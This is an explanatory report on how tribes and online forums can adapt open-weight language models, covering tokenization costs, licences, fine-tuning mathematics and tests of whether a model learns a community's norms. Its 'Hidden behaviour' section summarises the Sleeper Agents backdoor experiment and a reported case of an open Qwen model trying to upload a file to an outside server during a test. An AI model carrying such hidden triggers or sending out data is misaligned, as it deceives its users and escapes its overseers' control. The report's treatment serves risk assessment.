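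Even if a funder gave a tribe $1.2 million for pretraining, the tribe could not get 15 trillion tokens of text in its own language. Te Hiku's 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, fully transcribed at 150 words a minute, would come to 9 million words, or perhaps 20 million tokens. A common guideline for pretraining is about twenty tokens per parameter, so this archive would suit a model of one million parameters. Such a model would be thousands of times smaller than Mistral 7B and far too small to hold a conversation. A community that wants a general chatbot therefore has to start from a model that learned mostly from other people's text.

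### How a tokenizer divides text

Before a model can process a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Most makers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes, joins the pair that most often appears side by side in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "she shakes shoes". Byte-pair encoding first joins "s" and "h", because "sh" occurs three times, and then joins the space to "sh".

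If the sample is mostly English, common English words end up as single tokens, while words in a rarely sampled language stay in pieces. A character from a rare script may itself take two or three tokens. Researchers measure the difference with the tokenization premium:

premium = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in English, for the same text

A premium of 2 means that a text takes twice as many tokens as its English version.

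Câmara measured the premium for 31 languages with seven tokenizers, using 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. OpenAI's o200k, from 2024, was the newest commercial tokenizer tested and needed 6.8 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, 3.1 times as many for Yorùbá and 2.1 times as many for Guarani. The test used only one legal text, and all seven tokenizers date from 2023 or 2024. Câmara also declares a conflict of interest as the founder of LUA Vision, a Brazilian company developing language models with its own tokenizer.

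Other measurements give similar results. Churchill and Skiena compared ten older tokenizers on about 1,000 translated sentences and got 5.9 for Amharic with OpenAI's tokenizer. Roy, Roy and Patel's *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) used 120 passages from Python programming lessons and got 2.4 for Yorùbá. That is lower than Câmara's figure, perhaps because the passages keep code and error names in English. The Yorùbá text was also a machine translation that no fluent speaker had fully checked.

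*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) gives the most recent figures, from tokenizers in use that year. Age matters less than one might expect, since OpenAI kept o200k for its GPT-5 family and for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Across 124 translations of news text, the median premium ranged from 1.69 to 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Serval's company has built a French tokenizer, so it also has an interest in the subject, but anyone with the same texts can repeat the counts for the public tokenizers.

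| Language | OpenAI o200k | Qwen | DeepSeek | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.55 | Serval |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.34 | 2.36 | Serval |
| Guarani | 2.11 | 2.39 | 2.37 | Câmara |
| Yorùbá | 3.14 | 4.24 | 4.49 | Câmara |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.27 | 6.46 | Serval |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 3.83 | 7.69 | Câmara |

Tahitian is a close relative of Māori, so a Māori tribe might expect a tokenization premium of roughly two. The premium can vary greatly between tokenizers. For Khmer, Serval found a premium of 2.4 with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer and 14.3 with Mistral's.

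### What the premium costs

Suppose a Yorùbá-speaking congregation rents a model at $2 per million input tokens. Members ask 10,000 questions a month, each sent with a document that would take 5,000 tokens in English. In English, the congregation would send 50 million tokens a month and pay $100. Câmara's premium of 3.14 raises that to 157 million tokens and $314 in Yorùbá.

The premium also reduces how much text fits in the context window, which limits what a model can process at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds 25 of these documents in English but only eight in Yorùbá. Many programs resend the whole conversation with every new message, so a long conversation in Yorùbá also fills the window sooner than one in English.

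If the congregation ran the model on its own computer, it would not pay per token, but its members would wait longer for answers in Yorùbá than in English. At 30 tokens a second, a 300-token English answer takes ten seconds, and the same answer in Yorùbá would take about half a minute.

Models often give worse answers in languages with a high premium, though the premium may not be the main cause. Serval cites a study of 16 African languages by Lundin and colleagues, in which models were less accurate in languages whose words the tokenizer split into more pieces. Languages that a tokenizer handles badly usually also make up little of the model's training data, and either problem could lower accuracy.

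### When a low premium misleads

Some tokenizers have a low premium because they lack tokens for the language's characters. In Churchill and Skiena's results, T5, an older Google model, needs only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English. T5 most likely replaces long stretches of Chinese with a single "unknown" token, which Câmara calls unknown-token collapse. Churchill and Skiena suggest instead that T5's vocabulary includes many Chinese characters, but a Chinese character takes three bytes to store, and they count only ten three-byte characters in the vocabulary. The Waikato researchers saw a similar failure when they fine-tuned T5 to translate into Māori. It could not write long vowels, so *tāngata* (people) came out as *tngata*.

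Dividing by the English token count can also mislead. Câmara reports that Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese, has a premium of 1.61 for Guarani, and concludes that it needs fewer tokens for Guarani than every global tokenizer tested. That doesn't follow, because Tucano handles English poorly, and a high English token count lowers the premium. If Tucano needs 31% more tokens than o200k for the English text, the two need the same number for Guarani. Serval notes more generally that a tokenizer can lower its premium by getting worse at English. A community choosing between base models should therefore count the tokens in a sample of its own text and check that the tokenizer can turn them back into the original. Most open-weight tokenizers are free to download, and the test takes minutes.

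### Why the tokenizer is hard to change

A model's maker can easily include a language before training. When Serval trained small tokenizers on different mixtures of French and English, raising the share of French from zero to a quarter cut the premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising the share further helped very little.

Changing the tokenizer is much harder after pretraining. The model represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned during pretraining. A new token has no embedding, so someone has to train or estimate one. Serval also tried adding 24,269 French tokens to the existing Qwen3 tokenizer, which lowered the premium only from 1.56 to 1.43.

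For scripts whose characters take several tokens each, Churchill and Skiena propose adding one token per missing character and calculating its embedding from the tokens it replaces, which avoids retraining the model. In a small Llama model, across 12 languages, the new tokens often produced an internal state close to the original one. This is encouraging, but they did not compare the model's answers. The method also depends on the model having seen the language in pretraining, so it would do little for a language that is almost absent from the web.

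### Knowledge and memorised text

A base model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining. Câmara cites experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in which models learned new facts slowly during fine-tuning and made up more false ones as they learned them. Fine-tuning is much better at changing the form of an answer than at adding knowledge.

The Waikato tests show what can happen when a model lacks this knowledge. The researchers asked Falcon-7B, a model from 2023, in Māori for a poem about Kirikiriroa, the city of Hamilton. It replied in English, describing a cultural tourism business called Tuhia. The first word of the request was *tuhia*, which means "write". They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on Māori text, much of it machine-translated, and asked it about the Kīngitanga, the Māori King movement. It answered in Māori that this was the "King's Crown". Current models contain far more information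 about Māori history but may still lack a tribe's own stories and place names. A developer can add such facts to each prompt, but they take up context and the premium applies to them.

Models also memorise some passages word for word. If a company scraped a tribe's archive for training data, its model may be able to recite parts of the archive, and a fine-tuned copy may keep that ability. If the tribe builds a chatbot on that model, the chatbot could recite a story that the elders wanted to keep private, even though nobody in the tribe had added it. The tribe can rarely search the training data for the story in advance. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its data.

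One partial check is to give the model the opening of a text and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A tribe could run this check on its own computer with the stories it most wants to protect. Typing them into a company's chatbot would give the company those stories.

### Hidden behaviour

A base model could also contain behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Câmara points to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Because the researchers planted it deliberately, the experiment doesn't show that any released model has such a trigger. But if safety training aimed at bad behaviour can fail to remove one, training on a few thousand examples about tribal etiquette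 would probably fail too.

Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said in October 2026 that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment. Cohere competes with Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and one incident in a test doesn't show that anyone intended the upload. A community can largely prevent this kind of leak by running the model on a machine with no internet connection, since a language model can only produce text unless other software acts on that text. Disconnecting the machine doesn't stop the model from giving users bad advice.

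Downloading a model can also mean losing protections. Câmara notes that much of the safety of a large commercial assistant comes from separate filters on its inputs and outputs. The weights don't include these filters. A community that hosts its own chatbot for teenagers, for example, would have to add some.

### What the licences require

Licence terms vary by version as well as by company, as Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, sets out.

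| Base model | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek; GLM-5.2 from Zhipu | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| Open Qwen models; OpenAI's gpt-oss; Google's Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Custom | Separate agreement for model-hosting services above $20 million; show the name "Kimi K3" in very large products |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | Custom | The same $20 million threshold; display "Built with Muse"; follow Meta's use policy |
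| Meta's Llama 4 | Custom | Put "Llama" in the name of derived models; display "Built with Llama"; follow Meta's use policy |

The revenue thresholds will not affect a tribe or a forum, but the naming rule might. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, a community that distributes a derived model must begin the model's name with "Llama", which is awkward if the model is meant to be named after an ancestor. Lambert says that such branding rules have mostly not stuck, and that courts have not tested many of these licences.

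Use policies are a more serious problem because they let the maker decide what the community's model may do. In the licence for the first three Gemma generations, Google reserved the right to restrict use remotely, although it has no practical way to reach a copy on a disconnected computer. Google dropped these terms with Gemma 4. Zhipu tightened its terms between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 by adding a security review for companies above $10 billion.

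The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences suit a custodial project best. Both let a community change the model, keep the result private, or release it under stricter terms, though those terms may be hard to enforce. The original model stays available to everyone under its original licence, so a custodial licence could cover only what the community added.

### Whether makers will keep releasing weights

Many developers now build on Chinese models. Zhang (2026) reports in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen over six months in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. By the end of November, developers had published more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). These counts cover all developers,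 and community projects may choose differently. The Waikato researchers used American and French models as well as Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates.

A model released by an American organisation may be built on a Chinese base. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). A community that cares where its model comes from has to trace it back to the original pretraining.

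The supply of open-weight base models depends on business decisions that can change within months. On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept its weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. A month earlier, Meta had done the opposite and released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Chen (2026) describes this as a reversal (*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*), but according to Kitson (2026), Meta still keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder to itself (*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Governments could also intervene. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

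Flagship models are too large for a small community to run, so losing one matters less than it might seem. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open as a desktop model, but running it takes two top-end Mac Studio computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, is far more practical. At four bits per weight, its 27 billion parameters take about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card with some memory left for the conversation. Communities would be in greater danger if Alibaba and Google stopped releasing models of this size.

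A maker cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. The copy will work as long as someone has a machine and software to run it, but its knowledge stops at the end of its training, newer models outperform it, and programmers eventually stop maintaining the tools it needs. A community that moves to a new base model has to train its LoRA again, because the LoRA's small matrices fit only the weights they were trained with.

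The computing needed to adapt a new base model is cheap, as the earlier estimate shows, but checking the adapted model is expensive. When Te Hiku's engineers produced a speech recogniser with a better average score, it took language specialists to notice that the recogniser had begun to misspell words spoken in the local pronunciation. A community should therefore keep its training examples and a set of test questions with answers its members have approved. It can reuse both with a new model, which lets it change supplier in weeks instead of starting over.

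### Public models with documented data

Apertus avoids several of these problems. The two universities and the supercomputing centre behind it released the training code, the scripts that rebuild the dataset, and copies of the model from different stages of training, all under permissive terms. The pretraining text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English.

The makers also tried to respect objections to scraping by applying websites' January 2025 robots.txt files to older crawls and removing pages whose owners had since opted out. To keep the model from memorising whole passages, they used the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the training signal. In their tests, the model did not recite passages even after seeing them 128 times.

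A tribe that builds on Apertus can search the training data for its own material, which it can't do with Qwen or Llama. It can see how much text there is in its language and whether most of it is scripture. The makers of Apertus wrote a Swiss AI Charter to guide how the chat version handles controversial topics. A community that doesn't want Swiss guidance can start with the version from before that training, but it would also have to teach the model to chat, which takes many more examples than correcting an existing chatbot.

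This makes the base model easier to inspect but gives the tribe little power over it. If the tribe found its stories in the data, it could ask the Swiss team to leave them out next time, but it could not afford to retrain the model without them. The opt-outs also cover only websites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025. The station's robots.txt would not protect a recording that someone had copied to another site. The Swiss institutions answer to the Swiss public, so a Māori tribe has no more formal say in their decisions than in Alibaba's.

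Apertus is also weaker than the best commercial models. Ibrahim (2026), reviewing its first year for the Swiss broadcaster's news site swissinfo.ch, reports more than four million downloads and some practical uses, but weaknesses on key tasks that limit its competitiveness. In October 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative announced version 1.5, with better instruction following and longer context. It has also presented a version fine-tuned for in-house translation in Ticino, Switzerland's Italian-speaking canton. That is a narrow job in a major language, so it is little evidence of how well Apertus would work as the base for a tribal chatbot.

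Communities could get more from public projects by taking part before training begins. A language group could then supply text it was willing to share, name material to exclude, and ask for its language to be fairly represented in the sample used to train the tokenizer. Serval's experiment suggests that even a modest proportion of the sample can make a large difference, but it involved only two languages, and a vocabulary covering a thousand languages would have much less room for each.

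## How local fine-tuning changes a model

Once a community has its examples and a base model, a training program gives the model a few examples and calculates a loss, a number that is high when the model's probabilities fit the examples badly. For each weight it is allowed to change, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with the next few examples. Three passes through 10,000 examples, taken 16 at a time, require 1,875 steps.

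The program calculates the loss differently depending on the kind of data the community has collected. Suppose a forum like r/relationship_advice wants its model to tell people to leave a partner who threatens them, but the chatbot it starts with usually recommends a calm conversation. The forum could train the chatbot on members' replies, on their choices between two replies, or on both.

### Supervised fine-tuning

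Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good answers, which here would be posts and replies that members approve of. The loss for one pair is

loss = −[ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the n tokens of the approved answer. Each P is the probability the model gives to a token after processing the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. The natural logarithm, ln, makes unexpected tokens add much more to the loss than expected ones. A token the model gave a probability of 90% adds about 0.1, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6. The program adds up the losses of all the pairs.

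Pretraining uses the same calculation on plain text. In fine-tuning, trainers usually include only the answer's tokens in the calculation, so the model learns to write the forum's replies and not its posts. Unsloth's *Gemma 4 Fine-tuning Guide*, which comes with free training software, recommends this because it makes the tuned model more accurate.

The formula gives every token equal weight, although only a few tokens express the forum's judgement. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, and the base model gives "leave" a probability of 1% and each of the other 99 tokens 70%. The 99 ordinary tokens add about 35 to the loss, and "leave" adds 4.6, or 12% of the total. The program can therefore lower the loss considerably by training the model to phrase things as members do, without changing its advice. Unsloth's guide tells users to expect a steadily falling loss, but the forum would have to read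 the model's answers to find out whether the advice had changed.

Supervised fine-tuning needs people to write or find good answers, and it never shows the model an answer to avoid. Preference pairs show the model a worse answer alongside a better one, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons of two answers are often easier to collect than answers written by experts.

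### Reward models

The older way to learn from preference pairs begins with a reward model. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y) for giving answer y to prompt x. They assume that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(people prefer y⁺ to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

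Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, it is 88%. The loss for one pair is

reward-model loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

and the program averages it over all the pairs. A reward model that puts the preferred answer 2 points ahead has a loss of 0.13 on that pair, and one that puts it 2 points behind has a loss of 2.13.

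The trainer then uses these scores to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to an answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability its starting model gave to it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have moved apart. It is the average of ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the answers the chatbot now writes. The number β, which the trainer chooses, sets the penalty for moving away.

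Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people judged. Without the penalty, the chatbot may start giving strange answers that happen to score well, or the same answer every time.

### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning is hard for a small group to run because it involves several models, generates new answers throughout training and is often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the same pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

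They showed that a tuned model's probabilities already imply a reward for each answer. Apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt, that reward is β × ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], so an answer has a high implied reward if training has made it much more likely. Putting this into the reward-model loss gives

DPO loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β ln[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

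with every symbol as before. The program again averages over all the pairs. There is no separate penalty term, because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the comparison with the starting model already includes it.

Suppose the forum's base model recommends leaving 10% of the time and talking 90%. When training starts, π and π₀ are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises leaving to 30% and lowers talking to 70%, the first fraction becomes 3 and the second becomes 0.78. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss falls to 0.63.

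Each DPO training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the greatest weight on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. With it, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. These results show that DPO can teach a model a preference, but none of the tasks tested a community's norms.

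DPO can also make the preferred answer less likely even as the loss falls. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Some third answer then becomes more likely. A forum that trains its model to prefer "leave" over "talk to your partner" could end up with a model that rarely recommends either.

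### LoRA

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, and the program has to store extra numbers for every weight while it works. LoRA keeps each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. If the trainer chooses a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, 0.78% as many as W contains.

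The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so the program can add it to W after multiplying it by a fixed scaling factor. The changes are less flexible than in full fine-tuning, because every row of BA is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of A. B starts as all zeros, so before training the model answers exactly as the base model does.

In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. It cut the graphics memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved afterward from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They added LoRA only to the matrices that relate tokens to one another. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, a company that sells LoRA training, found much better results when LoRA was added to the model's other matrices too. Applied to all the matrices of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at a rank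 of 16, LoRA adds about 44 million numbers, roughly half a percent of the model's size.

Those 44 million numbers are plenty for a small community. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives a rough rule that LoRA works well as long as it trains at least as many numbers as there are tokens in the example answers. If the forum had 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each, they would total only 3 million tokens. Thinking Machines found that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets.

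However, the company measured supervised fine-tuning by its loss, which may be a poor measure of the advice a model gives. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. Two models with the same loss could therefore behave differently on questions outside the training data.

The added matrices, together called an adapter, are small and separate from the base model, so several communities can share that model. Maniapoto and Tūhoe, for example, could run one copy on one machine while each tribe keeps its own adapter. *ALTO* (2026) describes software that serves thousands of adapters from one processor.

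An adapter is also easy to remove. Whoever runs the machine can restore the original model by switching the adapter off, or by subtracting BA if it has been merged into the weights. The maker's instruction training can't be removed this way. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that this training rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it isn't a removable filter on a neutral core. A community that dislikes the advice the maker trained the model to give has to train against it, unless it starts from a version without instruction training.

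### Cost, hardware and time

A LoRA run on a model of 4 to 9 billion parameters usually takes between an hour and a day. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), about 10,000 experiments on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters averaged just under an hour each on one data-centre processor, including the time to generate the data and test the result. In *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* (2026), models of up to 8 billion parameters took three to seven hours each to train on an Nvidia A100. The 23 training runs in *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) averaged about 20 hours each on a desktop workstation.

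The machine a community needs often depends on how much memory training takes. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 31 gigabytes of graphics memory in *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026), more than most gaming cards have. Smaller models need less. According to Unsloth, Google's Gemma 4 E4B needs 17 gigabytes with ordinary LoRA and 10 with the base model's weights stored in four bits each. Unsloth also provides free notebooks that run on Google's computers.

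Renting a GPU is cheap. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median prices for November 2026 of $0.48 an hour for an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and $1.94 for an A100. Seven hours on the A100 would cost about $14. A project needs more than one run, because trainers have to try different settings and correct mistakes. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that all the computing for a fine-tuning study, including pilots and follow-up experiments, took 109 hours on rented RTX 4090s and cost $88.60.

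A community can also pay a company to do the training. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists prices per token. Training on 15 million tokens, the earlier estimate for 10,000 examples, would cost $6.60 for Qwen3-8B, about $11 for Qwen3.5-4B and about $22 for Qwen3.5-9B. DPO costs more per example, since each pair contains two answers and the program also has to calculate the starting model's probabilities. With LoRA, the program can calculate them by switching the adapter off, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model.

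The community gives up some control in exchange for this convenience. It has to send its examples to the company, and the company can stop offering the base model. In June 2026, Thinking Machines retired nearly 20 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, so customers can no longer train or run them there. A community that had fine-tuned one of them would need its own copy of the adapter and another place to run the base model.

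Skills are harder to obtain than processors. *ALTO* states that most organisations lack the expertise to train a LoRA on their own. Unsloth's software now lets users start a training run from a menu, which removes much of the programming, but someone still has to choose β and judge whether the tuned model's answers are right.

### The base model's pull

Low cost doesn't guarantee that training will move the model far enough. Reinforcement learning with the β penalty and DPO both aim at the same best result, which has an exact formula:

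π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π* is the probability of an answer in the ideal tuned model, and exp(r / β) means e raised to the power r / β. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 100%. The tuned probability is therefore proportional to the base probability times exp(r / β), which grows with the reward. If the base model almost never gives an answer, even a high reward may leave that answer rare.

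Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, but write exp(β × r). Their β is 1 divided by the β used here, so a β of 10 in their paper equals 0.1 here. A large β therefore keeps the model close to its base here, but lets it move further from its base in their paper.

To see how strong the pull is, suppose again that the forum's base model recommends leaving 10% of the time and talking 90% of the time, and that it gives no other answers. Dividing the formula for leaving by the formula for talking removes Z(x):

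tuned odds = base odds × exp(m), where m = [r(leave) − r(talk)] / β

Here m is the reward margin in units of β. The base model's odds of recommending leaving are 10 to 90, or 1/9. Recommending it 90% of the time requires odds of 9, which are 81 times as high, so m must be ln 81, or about 4.4. With a margin of 2, the odds rise only 7.4-fold, to 0.82, and the model recommends leaving about 45% of the time. If the base model had started at 1%, with odds of 1/99, reaching 90% would take a margin of ln 891, or about 6.8.

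| Reward margin, in units of β | Base model starts at 50% | Starts at 10% | Starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 4.4 | 99% | 90% | 45% |
| 6.8 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A fine-tuning margin that determines the answer when the base model is about equally likely to go either way can have little visible effect when the base model strongly favors the opposite answer. A community has the most reason to want its own model in the second case.

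The size of the margin depends on how far members agree and on β. If 70% of them prefer the advice to leave, a reward model that fits their votes exactly will score it 0.85 points higher (ln(0.7 / 0.3)). With β at 1, the margin is 0.85, and the tuned model recommends leaving only 21% of the time. With β at 0.1, the margin is 8.5, and it recommends leaving 99.8% of the time. The same votes can therefore produce a model that mostly keeps the base model's advice or one that almost always gives the majority's. Whoever sets β is partly deciding how to treat the minority, though they may see it as a technical setting.

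Lowering β also lets the model move further towards answers that the reward model has scored wrongly. A community can instead start with supervised fine-tuning on examples and then use DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend. The pull is then towards the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 10%, the margin needed to reach 90% falls from 6.8 to 4.4.

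### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the result of ideal training, but real training may stop short of it. The program takes a limited number of small steps, and trainers often stop early to keep the model from memorising its examples. Christian and colleagues write only that fine-tuning "approximates" this result. A forum might therefore calculate a final figure of 90% but measure a much lower one.

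It also takes the reward r as given. In practice, a reward model learns from a limited number of votes, some careless. Christian and colleagues also found that reward models inherit value leanings from the language models they start from, so the base model can influence the result through r as well as through π₀.

Supervised fine-tuning on its own has no β and doesn't follow the formula. With unlimited training, the model would reproduce the proportions in the examples, so if 80% of the replies to a certain kind of post advised leaving, it would advise leaving 80% of the time. The base model still affects the result because training starts from it and ends after a few passes through the examples.

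The formula's biggest gap is prompts that differ from the training data. It applies to each prompt separately and needs a reward for every possible answer, but members have judged answers to only some prompts. On other prompts, the effect of training depends on how far the weight changes carry over, which Rafailov and colleagues left as an open question for DPO. Training may barely affect some of those answers. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) found that fine-tuning contributed much less to models' processing of ordinary web text than of chat prompts, and less for prompts in languages with little training data.

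Fine-tuning can also change behavior it wasn't meant to change, as when the Waikato researchers' chat model lost its ability to chat. If a forum trains a model on posts about violent partners, the model might generate advice to leave a partner over an argument about the dishes. The forum would need to test the tuned model on ordinary quarrels, on threats from people other than partners, and on new posts like those in the training data.

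## How well locally fine-tuned models learn a community's norms

Someone has to test the model's answers to find out whether it now gives the advice a forum's members would give, because a falling loss isn't enough to show that. Researchers mainly use four kinds of test.

| Test | What the model does | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Answers survey questions about values | Answers that change when someone rewords the question |
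| Judgement task | Picks the answer or comment that members prefer | Advice that differs from what the model can recognise as preferred |
| Rated free answers | Writes answers, which people score | Fluent wording around a verdict members would reject |
| Behaviour in use | Does a real job, such as flagging comments | Failure at every other job |

Whoever designs the test decides what counts as a good answer. *CALMA* (2025) describes a process in which members of a community work out the scoring criteria themselves through discussion, but so far it is a proof of concept with two populations. Most of the tests below use criteria that researchers chose.

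### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are easy to run, and many studies score models against established surveys, as *Handle with CARE* (2026) notes. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested how reliable such scores are. It gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys, changing only the order of the options or whether the model replied with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. The same model could therefore appear closer to one country or another depending on the question format.

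A model's measured preferences also depend on the available options. In an earlier study, researchers made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

The researchers also checked whether a model's answers on a few topics predict its answers on others. They had models answer a survey as if they were people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores on all six of the survey's cultural dimensions. When they tried to recover the groups from only a few dimensions, they did little better than chance. The same happened with real people's answers, so the problem is partly the assumption that a few dimensions can represent a culture. A tribe that tests its model on hospitality may learn very little about how it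 answers questions about marriage.

Telling a model whose views to represent did not work well either. When models answered as people from a given country, their answers were on average 6.1 times as far from human answers as countries' answers were from one another. Using software to optimise the prompt with real survey answers cut this ratio to 1.9. Part of the gap may come from the method, because country-level figures tend to fall near the middle of the scale, while a model picks one option per question.

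None of these models was fine-tuned locally, and local fine-tuning might make answers steadier. Khan and colleagues still see some value in such surveys, but they recommend that researchers publish their test plan in advance and try to disprove their own results. A community can easily do the latter by shuffling the answer options, rewording each question a few times, and reporting the range of scores instead of the best one.

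### Recognising what a forum values

Forums allow a more direct test, because members have already voted on one another's comments. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities on subjects including games, science, politics and personal advice. They counted a comment as valued if its score was in the top 5% for its community, and as not valued if its score was below the 70th percentile. They excluded the comments in between, so the test leaves out most borderline comments.

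The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen comment that members valued higher than a randomly chosen one they did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table also shows F1, which combines the share of the model's picks that members valued with the share of valued comments that the model picked.

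| Model | Training | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt listing basic human values | None | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, with community description and preceding comment | None | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 4B, comment only | LoRA | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 4B, with community description and preceding comment | LoRA | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| ModernBERT | All communities pooled | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| ModernBERT | One model per community | 0.74 | 0.72 |

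A tuned Qwen model, also with 4 billion parameters, scored almost the same as Gemma, with AUROC between 0.64 and 0.70. ModernBERT, which did best, is an encoder, a language model that turns text into numbers for sorting or scoring and doesn't write replies. A community could use it to rank a forum's comments or score a chatbot's draft answers, but members couldn't talk to it.

With a plain prompt, the commercial models rejected more than 80% of the comments that members valued. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and the reasons it gave. GPT-4o often marked comments down for swearing or being short, and it treated in-jokes as irrelevant. Van Nuenen found a similar mismatch between cautious models and blunt members on r/relationship_advice.

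Members of different communities also valued different things, so no single standard for good comments will suit every community. In the advice forums, polite and supportive language was the strongest sign that members would approve of a comment, but in the gaming forums it was a weak sign that they would not.

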